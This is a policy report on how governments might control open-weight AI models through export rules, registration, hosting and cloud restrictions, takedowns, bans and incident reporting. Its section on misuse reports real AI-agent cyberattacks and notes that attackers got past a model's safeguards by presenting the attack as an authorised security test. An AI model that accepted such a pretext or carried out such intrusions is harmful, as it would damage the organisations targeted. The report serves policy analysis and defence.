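Export law gives governments another way to act before a model is public. Most countries with advanced industries list technologies that companies can't send abroad without a licence. These laws apply to files as well as goods, so a company can break them by emailing a design to a foreign customer. A government could add model weights to its list, then delay or refuse licences to export them.

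Lawmakers designed export rules for sales to a known buyer, where a licensing officer can check who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. Published weights have no particular buyer, and people abroad can download them as soon as people at home can. A government can keep the weights from foreigners only by stopping publication, which also keeps them from its own citizens. After publication, a licence requirement would burden domestic companies without keeping the weights from anyone. China and the US therefore exempt technology that is already public from their export rules, with few exceptions.

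### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), one part lists technologies that companies can never export, and a much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. Under regulations from 2001, officials have up to 30 working days to decide on an application, and another 15 to issue the licence once the parties have signed a contract.

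On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and imposes a temporary registration duty that took effect the same day.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the proposed conditions for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of these:

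- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict exports of models trained on China's "important data" and ban exports of those trained on its "core data", a more sensitive category, whatever their size. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

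Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. The compute condition may matter less for now, because Epoch AI estimates that training the earlier Kimi K2.5 took only a seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would treat different kinds of business in an interview published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

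| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Shares technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Offers a restricted model online, through an app, website or programming interface | No control |

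The spokesperson said that with an automatic licence, a company could export almost as soon as it filed. Online access falls outside the rules because the ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and a foreign customer who queries a model gets an answer but not the weights.

The automatic licence is for restricted technology, so a company presumably couldn't use it to publish something on the banned list. This could matter for models that are good at hacking. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could carry out attacks on simulated company networks, and a general model with that ability can also write malicious code. The ban could cover such a model if officials read it broadly, but not if it applies only to tools built for hacking.

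Officials had considered stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks since June, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. For open releases, the draft is close to the lenient end of that range. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls.

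The proposal was still a draft in late October, and the public could comment until 15 November. The restrictions take effect only when the ministries publish and implement a formal revision of the catalogue. The registration duty applies until then.

### The registration duty

Since 16 October, a company has had to register on the commerce ministry's website before exporting any technology in the draft. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

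The case of Manus, a Chinese AI company, helps explain the concern with ownership. As 荣 recounts, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the companies to cancel the sale in April 2026. Registration would give officials earlier notice of such a deal.

An open-weight release also seems to require registration, because the licence that comes with the weights lets people abroad use them. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, supports this reading. It reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

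English-language reports made this sound like official approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation saying the companies had "obtained" the rights to do these things. The Chinese text describes completing a registration, and the announcement mentions neither an approval nor a waiting period. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration didn't give the company its first access to foreign markets.

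Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then give the ministry details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. This suits a sale to one customer better than a free download, which has no price and could go to anyone. The announcement's summary of the form doesn't mention test results or safeguards, so officials could learn of a planned release without learning what the model can do.

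The registration duty doesn't seem to have slowed Moonshot down. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well above the proposed size limit, and Moonshot published its weights 12 days after announcing the model, while the duty was in force. Before the duty existed, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing that model.

### Published technology under US law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules don't apply to most technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without limits on sharing it further. A developer doesn't normally need permission from BIS to publish its own unclassified technology. American companies can therefore post weights online without an export licence, even though people in China can download them.

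A developer that gives weights only to selected researchers hasn't published them, so export rules can still apply if some of the researchers are foreign. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the US. Sharing a model with a limited group first could therefore require a licence, even if the developer could have published the weights without one.

The exclusion for published technology has exceptions. Under a 2020 rule, BIS controls files that are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online. BIS could try a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it would probably face the same First Amendment challenge as any other licence to publish, and it would do little about copies already abroad.

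The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly covered chips but also created controls on model weights, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) noted. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold China's ministries later chose. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reported exceptions for US allies and strict limits for embargoed countries. The rule did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open model, since a foreign government could download the better open model.

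Companies had 120 days to prepare, until May 2025. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that same month, as the newsletter AI Central recounts, so the control on weights was never really tested.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department went much further with two closed models in 2026. On 12 June, it imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released both models that month. The department cited national security, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

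*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated giving someone access to a model as an export, even though the weights stayed where they were. Mayer Brown called this legal theory novel. China's ministry took the opposite view in October, when it left online access out of its draft.

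Anthropic held the weights, so it was able to carry out such an order. A company usually can't verify every customer's nationality, but it can switch off a closed model worldwide and restore access when the government withdraws the order. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reports that the department had withdrawn the directive by 6 July, less than four weeks after issuing it.

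A similar order to Moonshot in December 2026 could have shut down the company's own Kimi K3.1 Pro service, but it could not have stopped others from using the copies they had already downloaded. An export order for open weights therefore has to come before publication to keep people from getting them.

### Effects on releases and users

The main argument for export rules on weights is that they give a government advance notice of a release and the power to delay it. China's system currently provides more notice than delay. Officials learn through registration that a listed model is about to leave the country, and an automatic licence would give them much the same information without holding the model back. Once the catalogue is in force, however, the ministry could quickly tighten the system by removing the automatic licence for models above a certain level of hacking ability and reviewing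 them one by one.

Such a review would also matter outside China, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. The US and EU struggle to test those models before release, while Chinese officials can demand information from the developers. Foreign governments would benefit only if China shared what it learned or held back a dangerous model. Chan reported progress on a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. For open models, a warning before release would be more useful, since an incident may occur only after the weights have spread.

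Opponents argue that export rules push users towards foreign models. The strength of this argument depends on which country has the best model. By Raschka's estimates, Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months in December 2026. If the US had blocked Ergo, foreign users could have downloaded the more capable Kimi, so Amazon would have lost customers and the rule would have given little protection. If China had blocked Kimi, users who wanted an open model could have turned to Ergo and been set back by about three months. That delay would have given defenders time to fix software, but Chinese developers would have lost users to an American rival.

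Controls on closed models can also push people towards open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's directive. A foreign company that had just lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and run it without depending on any American supplier, though it was a weaker substitute, several months behind the best closed models. No published figures show how many customers switched, and the restriction may have been too short to change many companies' plans. But any customer who did switch would no longer have been using a model whose developer could watch for misuse.

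The threat of a cut-off may matter more than the cut-off itself, because a company that has seen a government withdraw a model overnight has a reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve, even if the government soon reverses its decision. Chinese restrictions would put less of this pressure on users of existing open models, who could keep their copies but would lose later versions, including improvements and security fixes. Gradient Flow does not expect Chinese open models to disappear soon, but companies that build products on them would still be wise to test an alternative.

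Export rules on open weights make the most sense when the model is clearly ahead of any foreign substitute and the danger is specific, such as a new ability to build attacks. In that case, even a delay of a few months could help. A general restriction on large models would cover many that add little to what people can already download, and would give users more reason to switch to foreign models.

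### Applying the thresholds

A licensing office must decide which models its rules cover before it can delay any. China's draft would require four quite different skills.

The number of weights is the easiest condition to check, because an engineer can count them from the model's files in minutes. The limit is also easy to avoid, since a developer could train a model with 1.9 trillion weights instead of 2 trillion and lose little capability. Officials should therefore check the other conditions carefully when a model is just below the limit.

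Checking how much compute went into a model requires the developer's training records. An auditor can compare the developer's figure with the size of its cluster and the length of the run. On Nvidia H200 chips at 40% of their top speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million accelerator-hours, or roughly 97 days on 30,000 chips. If the developer's electricity bills or rental invoices suggest a much larger run, the auditor should ask what the extra computing was for. The rules also have to specify which computing counts, as the EU's do.

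The top-ten condition is the hardest to apply. Officials have to choose the tests, decide whether versions of one model count separately, and set a date for the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may belong in a general top ten, as 荣 suggests, but it did poorly on UK AISI's simulated network. An unpublished model won't be on any public ranking, so the office must either test it or trust the developer's scores. GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's private coding test is a reason not to rely on those scores alone.

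The draft's conditions for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are even more detailed. 荣 lists one that covers agents able to break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of the steps successfully. An office would need rules for what counts as a step and a standard set of tasks large enough to give a reliable result. If an agent succeeds on 90 out of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, so the test would not show whether it meets the 90% threshold.

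To apply the conditions on training data, the office needs lawyers who know which records count as "important" or "core" data, and engineers who can trace whether those records were used to train the model. It also needs someone with a security background to judge who might misuse the model. For an ordinary export, that person investigates the buyer, but for an open release the office has to assume that anyone could get the model, including a hostile government.

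玉渊谭天 argues that governments can do this work because testing a model costs far less than training it. Renting chips to test Kimi K3 for a week costs about $10,750, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $280 million at the same hourly rate. Finding people who can design the tests and interpret the results is a bigger obstacle than paying for the chips.

The US has an advantage here because BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department. BIS could ask CAISI to test a model while BIS staff handled the legal questions. BIS asked for more export control and enforcement capacity in its 2027 budget request, according to an April bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心). Hiring more licensing officers wouldn't be enough to apply a capability threshold. The officers would also need test results before the planned release date, and legal authority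 to delay the release if testing took longer.

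## Powers over hosts, cloud providers and business users after release

Export rules can do little about weights that are already public, but many users still depend on companies that a government can regulate. *Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights divide among several companies the work that a closed model's developer usually does itself. One company creates the model, and a site such as Hugging Face distributes it. Another team may fine-tune it, and a software company builds it into a product. A government can issue orders to each of these companies, though usually under different laws.

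The US voluntary review doesn't help once a model has been released. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

### The US power over foreign technology

The Commerce Department has a broader power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from suppliers that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Officials review transactions involving such technology under the procedure in the Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). They can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions if it poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The rules count both using a product and hosting an app for download as transactions, so they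 are probably broad enough to cover a model on Hugging Face or a cloud service.

Two precedents show how the department might use this power. The first came in June 2024, when it banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has deep access to users' computers. Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US customers from 20 July 2024 or provide updates from 29 September, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky software. Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company* notes that people who kept using the software faced no penalty but did so at their own risk.

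A similar ban on Moonshot would make it hard for large cloud companies to offer Kimi K3. The model's licence requires any company that sells access to it and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the ban would make that agreement illegal. If the ban also covered products containing Moonshot's technology, it could apply to American models fine-tuned from Kimi.

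The ban on updates would have much less effect, because a downloaded model keeps working as well as it did on the first day, while antivirus software without updates soon misses new viruses. The security argument would also be weaker, because a model on an American server sends nothing back to China. Officials would have to point to other risks. Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China.

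The second precedent, from January 2025, covers a whole category of technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited covered software transactions* bars carmakers from knowingly importing or selling connected vehicles that contain certain software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The prohibition does not apply to drivers.

Just Security suggests that test results could define a similar category of AI models. Commerce might, for example, prohibit cloud companies from selling access to any Chinese model that scores above a set level on ExploitBench. The rule would cover new developers automatically, whereas the Kaspersky approach requires a separate case for each company. Those cases can be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* on Kaspersky has a case number from 2021, three years before the ban.

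Officials would have to adapt the vehicle rule for AI models, though. It excludes open-source software, according to *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, so a developer might avoid an unadapted version by choosing an open-source licence. It also excludes components made before 17 March 2026 unless a supplier covered by the rule has altered them since. A similar cut-off date for models would exempt existing ones, even if an American company later fine-tuned them.

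The ICTS power also requires a link to a foreign adversary, so the government can't use it against Amazon's Ergo or France's Mistral Large 4, however dangerous they might be. The emergency-powers law behind it exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Commerce's restrictions on TikTok. A developer or user could argue that the exemption covers published weights too, in addition to making any free-speech claim.

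Parts of the US government have considered using these powers against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models in 2025. The White House also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Since no host can guarantee that a model is secure, this condition might have worked as a ban. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both plans, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban.

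Commerce also considered adding more Chinese developers to its Entity List. The list restricts exports to a company, so it doesn't by itself prohibit Americans from using what that company publishes. Axios' source thought listing the developers would effectively cut off US access to their models, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise. Commerce had already listed the company under its earlier name, Zhipu, when CAISI and Hugging Face's own staff downloaded and ran GLM-5.2 in 2026.

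### Download sites

Hugging Face (2024) describes itself as based in the US and France, which puts it within reach of American and European authorities. No general US law lets an agency order a site to remove weights because they are dangerous. Copyright owners can demand removal, as Meta did in 2023 after someone leaked its LLaMA model. The Commerce Department could also try issuing an order against a Chinese model under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules.

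The EU has a clearer route to getting a model taken down. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting site can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content online. The law defines illegal content broadly, so a regulator could argue that an unlawfully released model qualifies. In the UK, the Online Safety Act mainly concerns content that involves a crime, which wouldn't normally include the weights of a general model. China blocks Hugging Face and can order domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope to delete a file.

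Copies of an open-weight model can remain available after its developer withdraws it. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had downloaded the model uploaded it again to Hugging Face, and commercial hosts sold access to the largest version. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little basis for objecting.

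In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism. This made the model harder to find, but copies remained available through the Internet Archive. A government order would probably have a similar effect unless other large sites also had to remove their copies, and even then people could still share the model privately.

An order against a developer's own service may not affect the weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek-R1 and run it themselves, and the privacy complaint didn't apply to those copies because they sent no data to DeepSeek.

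### Cloud providers

A cloud company may run a model itself and sell access to it, or rent out machines on which customers load whatever they like. The government can easily find a company that sells access, because it advertises the model. Microsoft's catalogue page *Moonshot AI*, for example, listed Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2026. Analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) said most companies would struggle to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reported that in August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

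Large hosts disclose little testing of the Chinese models they offer. Just Security found only one case in which a major provider publicly said it had tested a specific Chinese model, when Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Microsoft leaves customers to assess the models' risks and safety. Amazon and Google have never publicly said that they tested a Chinese model. They may test them privately, but customers and regulators can't rely on tests they can't see.

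A government could require hosts to test a model before selling access to it, or to publish someone else's test results. Hosts could also filter requests and watch for abuse, which would restore some of the monitoring a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Customers could avoid these measures by renting a server and running the model themselves.

To deal with rented machines, officials need to know who is renting them. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. It was still a proposal in March 2025, when a research database listed it as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. The checks would not have covered American customers, and a foreign criminal might have evaded them with a stolen identity or through a reseller. Verifying a customer's identity also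 doesn't reveal which model they are running.

The US has since introduced narrower checks through its chip export rules. A January 2026 rule on chips for China requires buyers, among other conditions, to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). But US law still did not stop cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese firms, Hess (2026) reported on 6 November in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

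Within two weeks, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. About 760 Nvidia H200s would reach that threshold. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

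The rule had an immediate effect on servers outside the US. That same week, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. The Indonesian deal supports this for large computing contracts. But the rule restricts a Chinese company's access to chips for its next model or its own service, and doesn't stop an American or European from running a model the company has already released. Even for a Chinese customer, a data centre could run 47 copies of Kimi K3, each needing 16 H200s, before reaching the rule's threshold.

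### Software products and public procurement

Many people use open models without knowing it, because a software company has built one into its product. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both used Zhipu's models, according to Just Security. A government can regulate such a company under ordinary business law. A rule modelled on the connected-vehicle ban could stop it from selling products that contain a prohibited model, and EU authorities can order the withdrawal of a finished AI system that presents a risk. Officials still have to find out which model a product uses, since the company may have renamed the model. They could require software companies to keep a list of the models in their products and show it on request.

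The government can also set conditions as a customer. It can refuse to buy a product that uses a particular model even if it hasn't proved that the model is too dangerous for the public. In 2025, Texas and several other US states banned DeepSeek from government devices. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. According to Axios, limits on US federal purchases of Chinese models were still under negotiation in August 2026.

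Procurement can also make a voluntary standard binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can publish testing standards but can't force companies to follow them. Just Security proposes standards for weaknesses such as backdoors and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Cloud companies might adopt the standards first, because large customers and auditors ask for them. Federal agencies could then write them into contracts, and contractors would have to require their own suppliers to meet them.

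NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information followed this path. NIST published them as SP 800-171 in 2015, and defence contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. For years, most contractors assessed themselves, and the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme only in November 2025. A testing standard for models would need to take effect much faster, because open models trail closed ones by months. If the standard took two years to reach contracts, agencies would need to be able to update its tests without renegotiating every contract.

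Companies with no government customers can ignore procurement rules unless their own customers demand the same tests. The rules are also designed to protect the buyer. They can keep an insecure model out of a defence contractor's software, but they don't stop a criminal from using that model to attack the contractor.

### Private machines

Once someone has a model on their own computer, they can run it without involving any other company. An employer can forbid its use at work, and an inspector may be able to check a bank or hospital. Most businesses would probably delete a prohibited model, because an audit or a former employee might reveal that they had kept it. Police would normally need a reason to search an individual's computer.

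A government could make it a crime to possess a model. In 2025, the UK government proposed this for AI models designed to make sexual abuse images of children. Such a law is easier to justify when a model has no legitimate use. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,000 times in its first month. A similar law for that model would have threatened the researchers, companies and hobbyists who downloaded it, while the few dangerous users would have had the strongest reason to hide their copies.

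### The dispute over whether a ban would work

Opponents of a ban say it would restrict only people who obey the law. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up the argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop American companies and researchers but not "bad actors abroad".

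MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. He also argues that criminals would still need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon to run them, and US law applies to both. In his view, a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. He accepts that servers and companies outside the US are a problem, and wants cooperation with China to address it.

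The strength of each argument depends on the model's size. The table compares Kimi K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), with a model of 30 billion weights stored at four bits each.

| | Kimi K3 | 30-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 1.56 terabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Download time at 100 megabits per second | 35 hours | 20 minutes |
| Hardware | 16 H200 accelerators | Laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory |
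| Rental cost at $4 per accelerator per hour | $64 per hour | None |

Peng is right about the laptop model. Someone can download it quickly, share it on a memory stick and run it without anyone else knowing. A ban could remove it from major websites and commercial products, but would have little effect on a person who wanted to misuse it.

He is also right that copies of Kimi K3 would survive a ban. The download takes about 21 minutes at data-centre speeds of 10 gigabits per second, and the files fit on a single two-terabyte drive. MacCarthy's argument is strongest on running the model, which is harder than copying it. A ban could stop American cloud companies from selling access to Kimi K3, and few individuals own the 16 H200s needed to run it themselves.

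But a criminal can rent the hardware. UK AISI estimated that a successful attack by the later Kimi K3.1 Pro on one of its simulated networks cost about $42, less than renting 16 H200s for an hour. A company that rents out empty machines may not know what its customers run on them. To enforce a ban on rented machines, the government would need identity checks on much smaller rentals than the November rule covers, and a way to recognise a prohibited model without reading every customer's data. Foreign hosts could also sell access to the model, and a patient user could run it very slowly on a server with enough ordinary memory.

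The value of a ban therefore depends on whose behaviour the government wants to change. If the worry is that businesses will use an insecure model or lose control of an AI agent, a ban could prevent most of the harm, because most businesses would comply. It would also deter some casual criminals, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign state could get around it without much trouble.

A ban would also hinder defenders. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes an outright ban, partly because Hugging Face's staff relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on the company. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. A government could exempt security teams, but it would have to do so before an attack, because they couldn't wait for permission during one. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think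 tank, argues that the government should "regulate conduct, not code", because a ban on Chinese models would also hurt the American start-ups and scientists who use them.

A ban on hosting even the largest models will become less effective as the cost of running them falls. Kimi K3 already needs only half as many chips if they are the newest ones, and Epoch AI's 2025 finding suggests that models for home computers trail the frontier by a year or less. To match Kimi K3 on a 32-gigabyte graphics card, a model would have to fit the same ability into about a fiftieth of the memory. That may take longer than a year for hacking, because long attacks require more than the knowledge tested by short questions. Once such a model is public, a ban on hosting Kimi K3 would burden cloud companies without denying criminals the ability. The government should therefore give any hosting ban an expiry date,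 and renew it only if tests show that models for home computers still can't match the banned model.

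## Responding to misuse of a released model

If an attacker runs the model on a private machine, a government can't stop the attack by ordering a host to act. It can still detect the attack, work out what happened, warn other likely targets and limit the damage, but without a developer's records. The victim is often the first to notice the attack, and may never learn that AI was involved.

### Known attacks with open models

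The best-documented case became public because of the attacker's mistake. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model issue commands and use tools, and sent the agent instructions over Telegram. While carrying out one instruction, the agent put the hacker's whole working folder on the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the folder and published its findings on 30 July 2026.

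In a session from 7 May, the agent chose its own targets. It first looked for installations of a program called Langflow with a known flaw, found one and failed to break in. It then searched GitHub for a more promising flaw and picked one in n8n, a popular automation tool with 25,209 installations in China. The agent checked about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but couldn't get into any because the attack needed a web form that didn't require a login. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. In all, he tried to attack more than 460 targets.

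A more damaging attack hit Taiwan's government in early July. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes how the Israeli security firm Dream reconstructed the attack from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. CyberScoop wrote that the attackers used open-source models, but Lee notes that Dream could not determine which model they used. The open-source parts that Dream identified were two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, which can also direct closed models. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. They probably used a model with its safeguards in place, because they wouldn't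 have needed this pretext with a copy that had its refusals removed.

Evidence of wider use is less detailed. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI, including DeepSeek and other open models, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.

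Few such cases are known for a technology with so many users. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counted seven incidents involving AI agents, by three attackers. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that AI attacks were still rare and mostly not very successful. But the true number could be much higher, because researchers learned the details of both the Zhuhai and Taiwan attacks from files left online, and a more careful attacker would leave none.

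Public databases can also exaggerate what AI did. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, attributes data theft in the Zhuhai case to the AI-driven attacks, but Unit 42 found that the hacker stole the data manually.

### Investigating without the developer's logs

An investigator who has no developer's logs has to combine evidence from several other places.

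| Source | What it can show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host that sells access to the model | The customer's account, payments and requests | Requests the host didn't keep |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Who rented the machine, when, and where it sent data | Which model the customer ran |
| Attacker's machine | The model, its settings, instructions and target lists | Anything the attacker deleted or never saved |
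| Victim's systems | Which flaw the attacker used, what they took and how fast they worked | Usually the name of the model |

Even the attacker's own files may be incomplete. Unit 42 recovered settings, passwords for online services, attack programs and session logs from the Zhuhai hacker's server. It did not recover his conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, any instructions to the agent after the initial task, or a list of further targets that he had deleted.

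Investigators can sometimes tell from a victim's systems that an attack moved faster than any human could work, but they can seldom tell which model was used. They could compare the attack code with code that known models write. However, the tracing methods that researchers have tested require many responses to prompts the investigator chooses, and a victim has only what the attacker left behind.

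Sometimes records of misuse exist but investigators cannot get them. The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could have logged his requests and closed his account, just as a closed developer could. He also tried OpenAI's models, where safeguards blocked requests that broke the company's rules. OpenAI had already disabled an account it linked to the campaign when Unit 42 shared its findings. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their products. A foreign investigator would need China's help to get DeepSeek's logs, and is unlikely to get that help if the hackers work for the Chinese state.

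Identifying the model is still worth some effort. If it is an open model, a government testing body can download it, connect it to the agent program the attacker used and run the attack on a copy of the victim's network. This could show what the attacker is likely to try next and which defences would stop it.

### Who has to report an incident

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that cause a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of their model's involvement, a serious cybersecurity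 breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within fifteen.

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Misuse by an outsider normally counts only if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Taiwan's government would have fallen far below that threshold. Another category covers deaths and injuries resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, but nobody needs authorisation to download weights the developer has published.

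Suppose a criminal fine-tunes an open model with little compute and uses it to shut down a European hospital's computers. The criminal won't report the attack, and under the EU's one-third rule would normally not count as the modified model's provider anyway. The original developer must report only if its model has systemic risk and it finds out that the model was involved. The Act does not expressly settle whether a modified copy still counts as the developer's model. A company that rented the criminal a server has no reporting duty under either AI law.

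The remaining source of reports is the affected organisation, such as a hospital. EU cybersecurity rules require important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A 2022 US law directs the government to require critical infrastructure companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Since November 2025, China has required operators of such infrastructure to report major incidents within an hour.

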